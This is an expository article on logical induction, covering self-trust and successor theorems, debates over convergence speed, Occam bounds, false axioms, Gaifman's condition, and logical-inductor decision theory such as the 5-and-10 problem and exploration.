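Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's probabilities determine the choice. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which requires that, for every quantity X and number t, one's estimate of X be at least t on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t. Total Trust is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

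The condition has to cover all quantities, because trusting the expert about individual propositions is not enough. In one counterexample, a person has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three possibilities, and trusts the expert's credence in every proposition, including its conditional credences. A bet would gain 29 in the first case, lose 3 in the second and lose 13 in the third. The expert would accept the bet in all three cases, but by the person's own credences it loses 0.26 on average.

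The self-trust theorem has the form of the weaker condition, since it concerns one sentence at a time. But logical inductors also satisfy a theorem about quantities, *no expected net update under conditionals*:

Eₙ(Xₙ · S) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)" · S),

where S can now be a gradual test of whether the later estimate of Xₙ exceeds 0.7. If the reasoner considers this reasonably likely, then on the supposition that its later estimate will exceed 0.7, its present estimate is at least about 0.7. This has the form of Total Trust. The equivalence with handing over decisions does not follow automatically, because the proof by Dorst and colleagues assumes coherent credences over finitely many possibilities, and a logical inductor's prices are not coherent on any given day.

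### Whether the trust is deserved

A reasoner can trust its later beliefs even if those beliefs are inaccurate. Someone who believes φ to degree 0.7 and knows they will never change their mind satisfies both net-update conditions and the self-trust inequality for φ, whether or not φ is true. Their expected later credence is 0.7, and supposing it will be above 0.6, they still believe φ to degree 0.7.

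The trader in the example with the 10-cent gain also profits whether or not φ is true, because it sells its share of φ at the later price. The net-update theorems therefore apply even to independent sentences. They establish agreement between the reasoner's beliefs at different times. The evidence that a logical inductor's later beliefs deserve trust comes from other theorems, such as those on learning patterns and on calibration with feedback.

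The guarantees are also asymptotic, so on day 100 a logical inductor may price a sentence at 50 cents while expecting to price it at 90 cents the next day, or may expect its future self to react insanely.

The later prices in the theorems are those the same program computes if it runs exactly as written. A faulty memory chip or a person editing the program could change what a physical computer outputs on day m. Such a computer would be in Ulysses' position, and the theorems give it no reason to trust its later output.

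### Trust in a successor

A logical inductor can learn to rely on a different reasoner's claims if that reasoner has a good record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking results that Srinivasa Ramanujan had stated without proof. If a fast program produces only theorems, a logical inductor learns to believe each new theorem before it can verify that theorem itself. But this trust extends only to sentences, while an agent that considers rewriting its own code has to decide whether to let another program choose its actions.

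Researchers in agent foundations study a related problem called *tiling*, which is how to get an agent to approve of successors that reason as it does, so that its way of reasoning continues from one version to the next. One limited theorem about logical inductors covers an agent that chooses between two actions each day and takes the one with the higher expected utility. The agent's utility depends on the infinite sequence of its actions, though actions far in the future make very little difference.

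In the long run, the agent expects to do at least as well by keeping control as by letting a program B choose its actions for the next few days. The theorem measures any expected loss from keeping control relative to how much the agent's current choice can still change the utility. Otherwise the result would be trivial, because late choices hardly affect the utility.

The proof establishes the agent's trust in its future choices one day at a time. The agent prefers its own choice today because it picks the action it rates higher. The property called expected future expectations lets it treat tomorrow's estimates as a guide to today's, so it also prefers to make tomorrow's choice itself, and the same argument extends to the day after. Each step adds a small error. For a fixed number of days, the total error goes to zero, but if the number of days grows over time, the errors can accumulate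 faster than they shrink. An agent might therefore reject a plan whose benefit comes only at the end, such as a swim to a distant island, because at each stage it is slightly unsure that it will keep going.

The theorem also assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose" as highly as the action it will actually choose, even in a history where its last few actions were different. This assumption fails in an environment that predicts the agent's choice and punishes it, which would give the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

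Program B must fix its actions in advance, using a polynomial-time computation that doesn't depend on the environment or the agent's prices. A successor worth building would probably be at least as capable as the agent and would respond to what it observed, so the agent could not work out the successor's actions beforehand. The theorem also gives the agent an explicit formula for utility, so it can calculate the utility of actions it didn't take. Without such a formula, an agent that had never rewritten its own code would have no record of what happens when it does, and could hold a mistaken belief about the result indefinitely.

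## How long correction takes and what it costs

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues do not estimate how many days LIA needs to correct an error, and they prove that no program can give such an estimate for every theorem. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Running time

LIA does not have a definite running time. The running time depends on the order in which the trading firm lists its traders and the order in which the market maker tries prices, and the 2016 paper does not specify either order.

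Any choice takes a lot of computation. If a trader's time limit on day n is n¹⁰⁰ steps, it alone may take 10²⁰⁰ steps on day 100. The list includes polynomials of every degree, so LIA's daily work eventually grows faster than any polynomial. The market maker then has to search for prices, and for a strategy that mentions 20 sentences, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of whole-cent prices to try.

An inductor that does more computation each day may need fewer days to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues expect this trade-off but leave its exact form as an open problem. A short mathematical post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, describes one case. Any logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day in the sequence is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, form a new logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit.

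The proof turns a trader that exploits the new inductor into one that exploits the original. Suppose a trader needs 2 to the power n² steps for the nth reading. The fifth reading then takes about 34 million steps, but it happens on day 4,294,967,296 of the original market, so the trader is fast relative to the original day number. If it exploited the readings, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by copying it on those days and doing nothing in between. The number of days in the new market is therefore a poor measure of the computation required, since one of them can span billions of days in the original.

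*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example of what an inductor can gain from extra computation. Take a fast inductor and a sequence of sentences, the nth of which is true exactly when the fast inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. The fast inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A slower inductor can include traders that have enough time to run the fast one and work out whether each sentence is true, so its prices approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

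The average of the two markets is not a logical inductor. Its prices are near 75 cents for the true sentences and near 25 cents for the false ones, so a fast trader can tell from the price which way to bet.

### An objection to "eventually"

*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* is an essay by a blogger who goes by Rob. Tarn Fletcher linked to it on a research forum, where Rob and several researchers argued about it. Rob accepts the theorems but thinks the test behind them is too weak. The definition of exploitation depends only on whether a trader's possible gains are unlimited, not on how quickly the market removes the error that the trader profits from.

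Rob's main complaint is that the guarantees hold for one pattern at a time. Suppose an inductor learns the kth pattern on day 2ᵏ. It learns every pattern eventually, but by day 1,000 it has learned only the first nine, and there is no day on which it has learned them all. LIA is similar, because only finitely many traders have joined the firm on any given day.

Rob also imagines a version of LIA that stops adding traders at some absurdly large number. This would invalidate the paper's guarantees, but nobody alive would ever see a different price, so he concludes that the guarantees cannot be what would make such an algorithm useful in practice. He compares finding where a function equals zero by Newton's method, which uses the slope to get closer at each step, with trying all fractions in an arbitrary order. Both converge in a technical sense, but only Newton's method is useful.

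*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had applied the market method to predicting observations. In the forum discussion, Kosoy replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results. On this view, logical induction is an existence proof that a computable reasoner can have a certain set of good properties, and practical methods may come later. Kosoy gave neural networks as a precedent. Finding the network that best fits a set of examples is NP-hard in general, yet a simple method of gradual adjustment works well in practice, and nobody knows why.

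Kosoy also argued that every learner must learn some patterns later than others. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million observations, no learner can tell them apart before then.

Another participant, Alex, thought that logical induction was in a worse position than Kosoy's examples. A slow algorithm is much less encouraging if someone has already proved that no fast one exists. Alex argued that logical induction faces an even stronger barrier, because no program can compute how long to wait before a price is close to its final value.

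### Why no program can supply the waiting time

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges to a limit, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The limit is $1 for a theorem and $0 for a refutable sentence. Suppose a program g could take any sentence and return a day from which that sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. Alex derives a contradiction from this assumption, so no such program exists.

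1. Given a sentence A, run g to get a day n, then run the inductor up to day n and read the price of A.
2. Put A into a set S if the price is above 50 cents, and leave it out otherwise. A program d can do this for every sentence, answering "yes" if A is in S and "no" if it is not.
3. If A is a theorem, its price on day n is at least 75 cents, so A is in S. If A is refutable, its price is at most 25 cents, so A is not in S. An independent sentence may be in S or not.

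S therefore contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. A standard Gödel-style argument shows that no program can decide such a set. For any program d that answers "yes" or "no" for each sentence, arithmetic can express a sentence G that is true exactly when d answers "no" for G.

- If d answers "no", the record of its computation gives a proof that it does, so arithmetic proves G. But S contains every provable sentence, so d should have answered "yes".
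- If d answers "yes", the record gives a proof of that, so arithmetic refutes G. But S contains no refutable sentence, so d should have answered "no".

If arithmetic is consistent, neither answer is possible, so the program g cannot exist.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version in which the waiting time has to be right only for theorems. Suppose a program f gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. To test whether a sentence A is a theorem, one could search for a proof of A and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the one f gives for it on which A's price is below $1 by more than that margin. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, the limit of its price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches together would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can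 do, so f cannot exist.

It follows that every computable estimate of the waiting time is too short for some theorem, even an estimate that applies the Ackermann function to the theorem's length.

The problem remains even though the inductor can learn to predict theorems long before their proofs arrive. A logical inductor learns to price any efficiently listed series of theorems near $1, but the series can be one theorem repeated every day. A program that could compute when the inductor learns each series could therefore also compute when the inductor becomes confident of each theorem.

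However, the proof applies to any program whose answers approach "true" for all theorems and "false" for all refutable sentences, not just to logical inductors. A program that only searches for proofs has the same problem, since no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Alex's argument rules out a computable bound on how long correction takes for every method of this kind, so it gives no reason to prefer another one to logical induction.

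### Counting mistakes instead of days

Nobody can compute when LIA will have corrected an error, but the construction limits how much a given trader can gain from its errors. Kosoy and another participant in the discussion compared this to the "mistake bounds" of learning theory, which limit how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them.

The bound follows from two limits built into LIA: the trading firm gains less than 1 dollar in total, and its traders lose at most 2 dollars between them after weighting. If a trader has weight w in the firm and has gained G dollars in some plausible world, then

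wG − 2 < 1, so G < 3/w.

Take trader number 20, and suppose that its losses always stay below $1. The budgeter leaves all its copies unchanged, including the one with a budget of only $1. Their combined weight is

2⁻²⁰ × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2⁻²⁰,

so the trader can never gain more than 3 × 2²⁰ = 3,145,728 dollars.

Suppose this trader buys shares in theorems from some series whenever they cost 90 cents or less, but never holds more than one share that the deductive process has not yet settled. It gains at least 10 cents per share, so it can make at most 31,457,280 purchases. This bound does not cover the theorems the trader skips while it waits for a proof. If proofs take longer and longer to arrive, LIA may underprice a great many theorems between purchases.

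For riskless bets, the bound can also give a date from which an error stays below a given size. Suppose trader 20 instead bets on the gap between the prices of A and "not not A", trading 100 million shares for each dollar of the gap. A gap of 20 cents would earn it 100,000,000 × 0.2² = 4 million dollars in one day, which is more than its limit. The gap therefore stays below 20 cents from day 20 onwards.

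This does not work for an unproved sentence. A trader that buys 100 million shares at 50 cents could lose 50 million dollars in a plausible world. Only copies with budgets of about 50 million dollars or more can place the full order, and their combined weight is roughly 2 to the power −50,000,000. The resulting limit is far too high to rule out the price of 50 cents.

### Patterns that take a long program to state

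Kosoy suggested giving each trader a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its program in bits. Each extra bit then doubles the limit on what the trader can gain.

| Length of the program | Limit on gains | Limit on the number of 10-cent gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $3.1 million | 31 million |
| 100 bits | $3.8 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 × 10³¹ |
| 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) | $3.2 × 10³⁰¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰² |

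Before learning a pattern that takes two lines of code to describe, LIA could therefore make more mistakes than any physical computer has time to make. These are upper limits. LIA may learn the pattern much sooner, for example if a shorter program captures most of it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

LIA's original weights are much worse because they depend on a trader's position in the list. If the list goes from shorter programs to longer ones, and every string of bits counts as a program, more than a million programs come before the first 20-bit one. That program's weight is then about 2^−1,000,000, and the limit on its gains has more than 300,000 digits.

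Kosoy considered a bound like this useful if simple patterns matter most. Statisticians fitting a curve to data, for instance, often do well by trying simple curves first, because many real quantities vary smoothly. Rob agreed that a good ordering of the traders might lead to a practical algorithm. But he thought the ordering would then explain the good results, and the criterion allows any ordering.

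A trader can have any fact built into it, however good the ordering is. Suppose exactly one of a million statements is true and nothing the inductor has learned favours any of them, so it prices each at about a millionth of a dollar. A trader that happens to have the right statement built in can multiply its money by a million. The participant who pointed this out did not think such gains should count as mistakes by the market. He also answered part of Rob's complaint about learning one pattern at a time by noting that a single trader can look for a growing number of contradictions and statistical patterns at once, so an inductor that cannot be exploited by it has to get all of them right together.

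### Forecasting with partial knowledge

Kosoy defended the method partly by arguing that it may be more useful for forecasting than for logic. Kosoy replaces sentences with a sequence of observations, and theorems with *incomplete models*, which describe some features of the sequence and leave the rest open. One such model of a string of bits requires each even-numbered bit to equal the bit before it, but doesn't restrict the odd-numbered bits. A forecaster could learn this rule even if nothing could predict the odd-numbered bits.

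The main theorem covers any countable set of incomplete models. If the true source of the observations satisfies one of them, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to agreement with that model. The method is essentially LIA's, with "gamblers" in place of traders.

Kosoy also proves that certain errors have a finite total. This applies to betting strategies whose expected gain is always at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk. If the forecaster withstands a gambler that uses such a strategy cautiously, the strategy's total expected gain against the forecasts over all time is finite with probability 1. For example, if each error of a certain kind offers an expected gain of at least 5 cents, the forecaster can make only finitely many of them.

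The theorem doesn't give a number for that total, and the convergence theorem doesn't give a rate. The paper also sets aside computing time. In the forum discussion, Kosoy had not proved a numerical limit on the total error but expected that one could be proved, depending on the weight of the correct model. Rob replied that slow convergence is an even bigger problem for forecasting than for logic.

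Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing a version that needs less computation in a limited domain, with very fast traders and an approximate search for stable prices. One participant in the discussion doubted that a practical algorithm would look much like LIA, because LIA has to find a fixed point every day, which is hard.

### A market that starts with the final prices

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by a researcher who uses the name Diffractor, argues that a market would fail the test if it skipped this long correction and held, from the first day, the prices that a logical inductor eventually approaches. No program can compute all of those prices in any case.

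The proof uses independent sentences that describe an endless string of bits. There are two sentences about the first bit, four about the first two bits, and 2ᵐ about the first m bits. Exactly one sentence in each group is true. If the prices are coherent, each group's prices add up to $1, so at least one sentence about the first m bits costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

A trader goes through all these sentences in order. Each day it sells its shares for a dollar and spends that dollar on shares in the next sentence. Prices never change, so it never risks more than that dollar. When a sentence about the first 20 bits costs 2⁻²⁰ dollars or less, the trader buys at least 1,048,576 shares, each worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

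These gains can all occur in the same world. If we start with the cheaper first bit and keep adding the cheaper next bit, we get one infinite string. For every m, the sentence stating its first m bits costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

LIA withstands this trader because its prices can move. Because the trader's gains are limited, it cannot keep buying ever more shares for a dollar. On some days when the trader tries to buy, the market maker has to set a price above the final price. If the trader buys at that higher price and sells after the price has fallen again, it loses money.

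Diffractor took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strict and suggested two ways to relax it. One would ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of worlds with total probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity in some world, whereas in the example it is usually −$1, with occasional spikes.

A comment on the post sketches an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could spend 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, each time buying at least one share in a longer conjunction that is priced low enough. It would spend at most a dollar in total. If all the conjunctions were true, the total value of its shares would grow without limit, and it would never have to sell them.

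The result came up again in 2021, when a reader commenting on an introductory guide to logical induction found it troubling. Another participant replied that the important property is meeting the criterion for *every* deductive process. The 2016 paper defines the criterion for one deductive process at a time, but its algorithm works with any of them.

A market with constant prices cannot work for every deductive process. Suppose one process eventually proves A and another eventually proves "not A". The price of A has to approach $1 with the first and $0 with the second, so a method that works with either process has to change its prices as theorems arrive. A market that starts with the right final prices suits only one of these processes, and whoever set the prices had to know in advance what that process would prove.

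The participant also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that some constant markets meet. As the participant remembered the result, possibly with some further technical assumptions, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. Relaxing the criterion would then admit no new general methods of learning, only price lists made for particular deductive processes. Sam Eisenstat had done most of the work of finding the proof, which had not yet been written up when a reader later asked about it.

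## Which starting defects are repaired and which remain

A logical inductor can start from almost any prices and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. Bostrom hoped more broadly that a superintelligence could start with roughly right components and fix their remaining errors itself. The theorems support this hope for starting probabilities, but not for false axioms, true laws that have no proof, or mistaken beliefs about actions the reasoner never takes.

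### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) lists four things that the designers of a superintelligent machine would have to choose: its goals, its decision theory (the rule by which it picks actions), its epistemology, and whether people review its plans before it acts. In Bayesian terms, he treats the epistemology as a prior, the probabilities that the machine gives to possible worlds before it has observed anything.

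Bostrom worries less about a machine with a hopeless prior, which would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous, than about one that reasons well almost everywhere but is wrong about something crucial. If its prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe, for example, no amount of astronomical evidence can raise that probability.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic, because enough evidence and analysis tend to remove the effect of moderate differences between priors. Suppose one reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of 50 percent and another gives it 1 percent. They then make 20 independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The observations multiply the odds by 2²⁰, about a million, which raises the first reasoner's probability above 99.9999 percent and the second's to about 99.99 percent. A reasoner that starts at zero stays at zero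 whatever it observes. Bostrom concludes that designers need only avoid priors so extreme that the machine could never learn vital truths. In a note, he suggests that a mixture of many different priors might work.

Bostrom thinks a mistake in the decision theory is more likely to be permanent. A machine could replace its decision theory at any time, but if the one it has is bad enough, it may see no reason to. It may also see the reason too late. For example, an agent that gives in to blackmail would benefit from becoming one that refuses, but once it has received a credible threat, it is too late to deter the blackmailer.

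Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in early 2015 that people don't have to settle decision theory before building human-level AI, and that they could leave both it and the problem of stable self-improvement to such a system. An agent that improves itself cannot formally trust its own reasoning, but Christiano expected a human-level reasoner to handle this correctly as a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty.

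MIRI, by contrast, chose to work on problems that it thought people could not safely hand to an AI. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, includes decision theory and logical uncertainty, and has a separate section on designs that tolerate errors.

Bostrom's argument about priors assumes that a superintelligence has already worked out what the evidence implies. A logical inductor has to work this out itself, so the theorems about it address whether a reasoner can overcome a bad start by thinking as well as by observing.

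### Bad prices and odd weights

Logical inductors fully recover from bad prices for sentences that the theory proves or refutes. If somebody replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the whole sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in finitely many days.

A logical inductor also cannot end up with the kind of dogma that worries Bostrom. Its probability for a sentence converges to 0 only if the theory refutes the sentence, and to 1 only if the theory proves it. If the theory leaves open whether the universe is infinite, the inductor's probability that it is infinite converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

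Garrabrant and colleagues also prove how far from zero the limit must stay. Let K(A) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence A, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that, if the theory does not refute A,

limit price of A ≥ C · 2^−K(A).

A logical inductor's limiting price for a sentence A is above $0 if the theory does not disprove A, and below $1 if the theory does not prove A. Garrabrant and colleagues call these limits *Occam bounds*, because they guarantee a larger distance from $0 and $1 for simpler sentences.

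To see why the bound holds, suppose there were no such constant. Then for every i, some sentence A that the theory does not refute would have a limit price below 2^−i × 2^−K(A). A trader could set aside 2^−L dollars for each program of L bits, which adds up to at most $1 in such a code, and spend each amount only if the price of the sentence that the program prints fell below 2^−i × 2^−L dollars. For at least one sentence, it would then get more than 2^i shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. A single trader could run this strategy for every i, dividing the ith stake by i². It would never lose more than $1.65, but its possible gains would be unlimited.

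The bound rules out a probability of zero but doesn't ensure that the probability is reasonable. For a sentence that takes 100 bits to describe, it guarantees only a probability of at least C × 8 × 10⁻³¹, and C may itself be tiny.

LIA's arbitrary ordering of traders affects C and everything else about its early beliefs. A bad ordering only delays the right price for a sentence that the theory proves or refutes, but it can change the final price of an independent sentence.

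Suppose the language has a symbol H for the result of a coin toss, and the axioms do not mention it. If one logical inductor's price for H converges to 30 cents, swapping H and "not H" in every sentence produces another logical inductor whose price for H converges to 70 cents. Both use the same axioms, but no amount of further computation makes them agree on H. If somebody looks at the coin and adds the result to the deductive process, both prices converge to the correct value.

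Bostrom's argument has the same limit, since it requires evidence that bears on the question. Two logical inductors can also disagree permanently about whether arithmetic is consistent, and they have no observation that would settle it.

### Patterns that no trader can compute in time

Many of the priors in the literature give zero probability to a universe that no computer could simulate, and Bostrom points out that nobody understands well what would follow if the universe were like that. A logical inductor does not rule this out, because it keeps the probability of the sentence "no program generates these observations" above zero unless the theory refutes it. But its predictions still come from polynomial-time traders, so it may give this possibility some probability without being able to predict anything from it.

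The time limit on traders causes a similar defect within arithmetic. If the sentences in a sequence take too long for polynomial-time traders to settle, a logical inductor may always learn each answer after the day it was due. Running the inductor for longer does not help, because later sentences need more computation too. Repairing the defect would require rebuilding the inductor with a longer time limit for traders.

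### A false axiom

A false axiom is the closest thing in the framework to Bostrom's false dogma, because the reasoner never doubts what the deductive process supplies. A theorem about conditional probabilities shows that the logical induction criterion does little to expose such an axiom.

Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. If "A and B" costs 2 cents and B costs 5 cents, the price of A given B is 40 cents. A trader can bet on A at that price, conditional on B, by buying one share of "A and B" and selling 0.4 shares of B. The trader pays 2 cents and receives 2 cents, so the bet costs nothing to place.

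| | Value of the share bought | Owed on the shares sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B true, A true | $1.00 | $0.40 | +$0.60 |
| B true, A false | $0 | $0.40 | −$0.40 |
| B false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A bet made at prices conditional on B is void if B is false, and a trader can reproduce it with a pair of trades in the original market. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices in the worlds where B is true could therefore exploit the original market too. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor, so its prices conditional on B also form a logical inductor over the original theory with B added as an axiom. This theorem, *closure under conditioning*, applies to any B consistent with the theory, even if B is false.

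The sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is almost certainly false, but by Gödel's second theorem, adding it to Peano arithmetic creates no contradiction if Peano arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor built on the extended theory becomes certain that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will eventually succeed, but it always expects the contradiction to turn up later than any date it can compute.

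This reasoner has all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, including calibration and trust in its later beliefs. The mistake does not show up in the calibration theorems because a sentence counts as true there if the theory proves it, and this theory proves some false sentences.

The framework also has no way to withdraw an axiom, because a sentence that enters the deductive process never leaves it. If a new axiom contradicts the others, the process may eventually produce both a sentence and its negation, which proves that one of the axioms is wrong. No world is plausible after that, so a trader's gains count on only finitely many days and every market satisfies the logical induction criterion, however bad its prices are.

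A designer can reduce this risk by giving the reasoner fewer axioms and letting it assign probabilities to the doubtful ones. A logical inductor gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, much like the mixture of priors that Bostrom suggests. It could start without the axioms of Peano arithmetic and still give a positive probability to all of them being true together. But the theorems about self-knowledge and self-trust require a theory that can already describe computations, so the designer has to get at least that much right.

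### True laws that have no proof

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but arithmetic cannot prove it. The deductive process will confirm it for 4, 6, 8 and every later even number. A logical inductor's price for each of these instances converges to $1, but its price for the conjecture itself converges to something lower.

Gaifman's condition would remove this defect. It requires that

P(for every x, A(x)) = the limit of P(A(1) and A(2) and … and A(n)) as n grows.

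According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that if a reasoner's final beliefs are coherent and a program can approximate them, they must violate this condition in at least one case.

1. Take a law whose instances a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If the law is true, arithmetic proves every instance, so the condition gives the law probability 1. If it is false, a counterexample refutes it and it gets probability 0.
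2. Now take a law with two layers, such as "for every x, there is a pair of twin primes above x". If it is true, arithmetic can prove each instance by exhibiting a pair, so the law gets probability 1. If it is false, there is some x with no twin primes above it. "There are no twin primes above x" is then a true law of the kind in step 1, so it gets probability 1 and the two-layer law gets probability 0.
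3. The reasoner's prices would therefore end up on the correct side of 50 cents for every two-layer law. By a standard result in computability theory, no program can achieve this for all such laws, even if it may change each answer any finite number of times and never has to announce that it has finished.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, connect this to an older project of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a system of inductive logic that used a language rich enough for all of empirical science and could serve as the design for a learning machine. They examine Gaifman and Snir's framework, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and Gaifman's condition holds, and prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth for arithmetic, which a theorem of Alfred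 Tarski rules out.

This is a much worse failure than being uncomputable. A logical inductor's final prices are also uncomputable, but they are definable in arithmetic as the limits of prices that a program computes. Mercier and colleagues also try a weaker framework that relies on provability instead of truth. It allows probabilities that are definable in arithmetic, but none that are computable.

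A logical inductor is computable every day because it gives up coherence on any particular day and Gaifman's condition altogether. The practical loss is probably small. If Goldbach's conjecture is true and a decision depends only on its first f(n) cases, for any computable f, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that those cases all hold and stays unsure only about the full conjecture.

### Actions the agent never takes

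The reasoner loses money on a wrongly priced theorem when the proof arrives, but it may never lose money on a wrong belief about an action, because an agent that thinks an action is worthless has no reason to try it.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 every day, getting a utility of 0.5 for 5 and 1 for 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility from each action, then picks the action with the higher estimate. It ought to learn to take 10, but Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it always ends up taking 5.

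In this inductor, a single trader starts with most of the money. It places conditional bets that push the expected utility of taking 5 to about 0.5 and the expected utility of taking 10 to about 0. The agent therefore takes 5, which voids the trader's bets about 10. Its bets about 5 are accurate, so it loses nothing and does the same the next day. Other traders may correctly value 10 at 1, but their bets on it are void too, so they never gain the money needed to move the price.

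A reader asked whether such a dominant trader represented the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that logical inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider the worst case. He expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he called this a difficult question.

Eisenstat also pointed out that proofs can solve this puzzle. If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the logical connectives, the agent takes 10. But researchers want to use logical inductors for decisions where no proof of an action's consequences is available in time.

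### Trying every action now and then

The usual remedy is exploration. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below, say, 1 percent. The probability of taking 10 cannot stay below 1 percent, because the agent would then take 10 every time and traders would profit by betting on it. The probability settles near 1 percent, and the agent takes 10 about once in a hundred decisions, at times the inductor cannot predict. The dominant trader now loses money on its bets about 10, and the agent eventually takes 10 almost every day.

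Occasional exploration can be disastrous if one of the actions is fatal. An agent with a 1 percent chance of trying a fatal action at each decision has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. A reader suggested keeping the inductor's probability for each action above some minimum instead of making the agent sometimes take it. Eisenstat explained that this does not work because a conditional bet pays only if the action is taken.

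Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. Garrabrant changes the utility to

(number taken + 100 × the probability the inductor gave to the agent taking 5) / 1,000.

The inductor predicts the agent's choice, and the large reward depends on the inductor expecting 5. An agent that takes 5 on 99 percent of days therefore averages about 0.104, while one that takes 10 that often averages about 0.011. But the prediction is the same whichever action the agent takes on a given day, so taking 10 always seems better by 0.005. The agent learns to take 10 and ends up with about a tenth of what it could have had. Its observations are accurate, but they show only the effect of taking 10 unexpectedly.

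Garrabrant's second obstacle is a flaw in how the agent decides, and better beliefs do not fix it. Suppose the agent sees a random bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus, provided that a powerful predictor, which has not seen the bit, expects it to take 5 when the bit is 0. The utility is now

(number taken + bonus) / 1,000,

where the bonus is up to 100.

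| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Take 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.0575 |

When the bit is 0, the agent cannot get the bonus, so it takes 10. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. It therefore always takes 10 and never gets the bonus. Before seeing the bit, it would want to commit to taking 5 on a 0, much as Bostrom's agent should commit to refusing blackmail before a threat arrives.

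Updateless decision theory solves the problem for a Bayesian agent by having it choose a policy according to its prior, before it considers the bit. Garrabrant notes that a logical inductor's beliefs do not have the form of a prior plus evidence, so an agent that uses them has nothing like a prior to go back to.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) includes the testing of actions in its definition of a rational agent. The agent faces a sequence of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses an option each time and estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* also recommends an option and promises a reward.

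The agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also needs a good reason to keep ignoring any hypothesis that promises more than it expects to get. If a hypothesis does this infinitely often, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis then has a record, which is the sum of

reward received − reward promised

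over all the tests. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls towards minus infinity.

Suppose an agent always takes 5 and expects a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis "take 10 and get 0.9" always promises more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test it. Each test gives a reward of 1, which is 0.1 more than promised, and this surplus is added to the hypothesis's record. After 100 tests the record is +10, and it never falls, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis. It has to raise its estimate to at least 0.9, and because it may not overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.9 on average. Further hypotheses that promise 0.99 and 0.999 push the average towards 1. If taking 10 gave a reward of only 0.3, the record after 100 tests would be −60, and the agent could reject the hypothesis for as long as the bad results continued.

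The tests can become rarer over time. An agent that tests a hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 tests in the first million days. Unlike exploration at a fixed rate of 1 percent, this testing need not lower the agent's average performance in the long run.

The agent learns to bet on mathematics by the same method. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. Following it always earns x, so the agent must eventually expect at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following these hypotheses earns at least that much on average, so the agent must also eventually expect at least about 0.5. The agent can choose badly at first, but to earn as much as it expects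 in the long run, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, except in a share of decisions that shrinks to zero.

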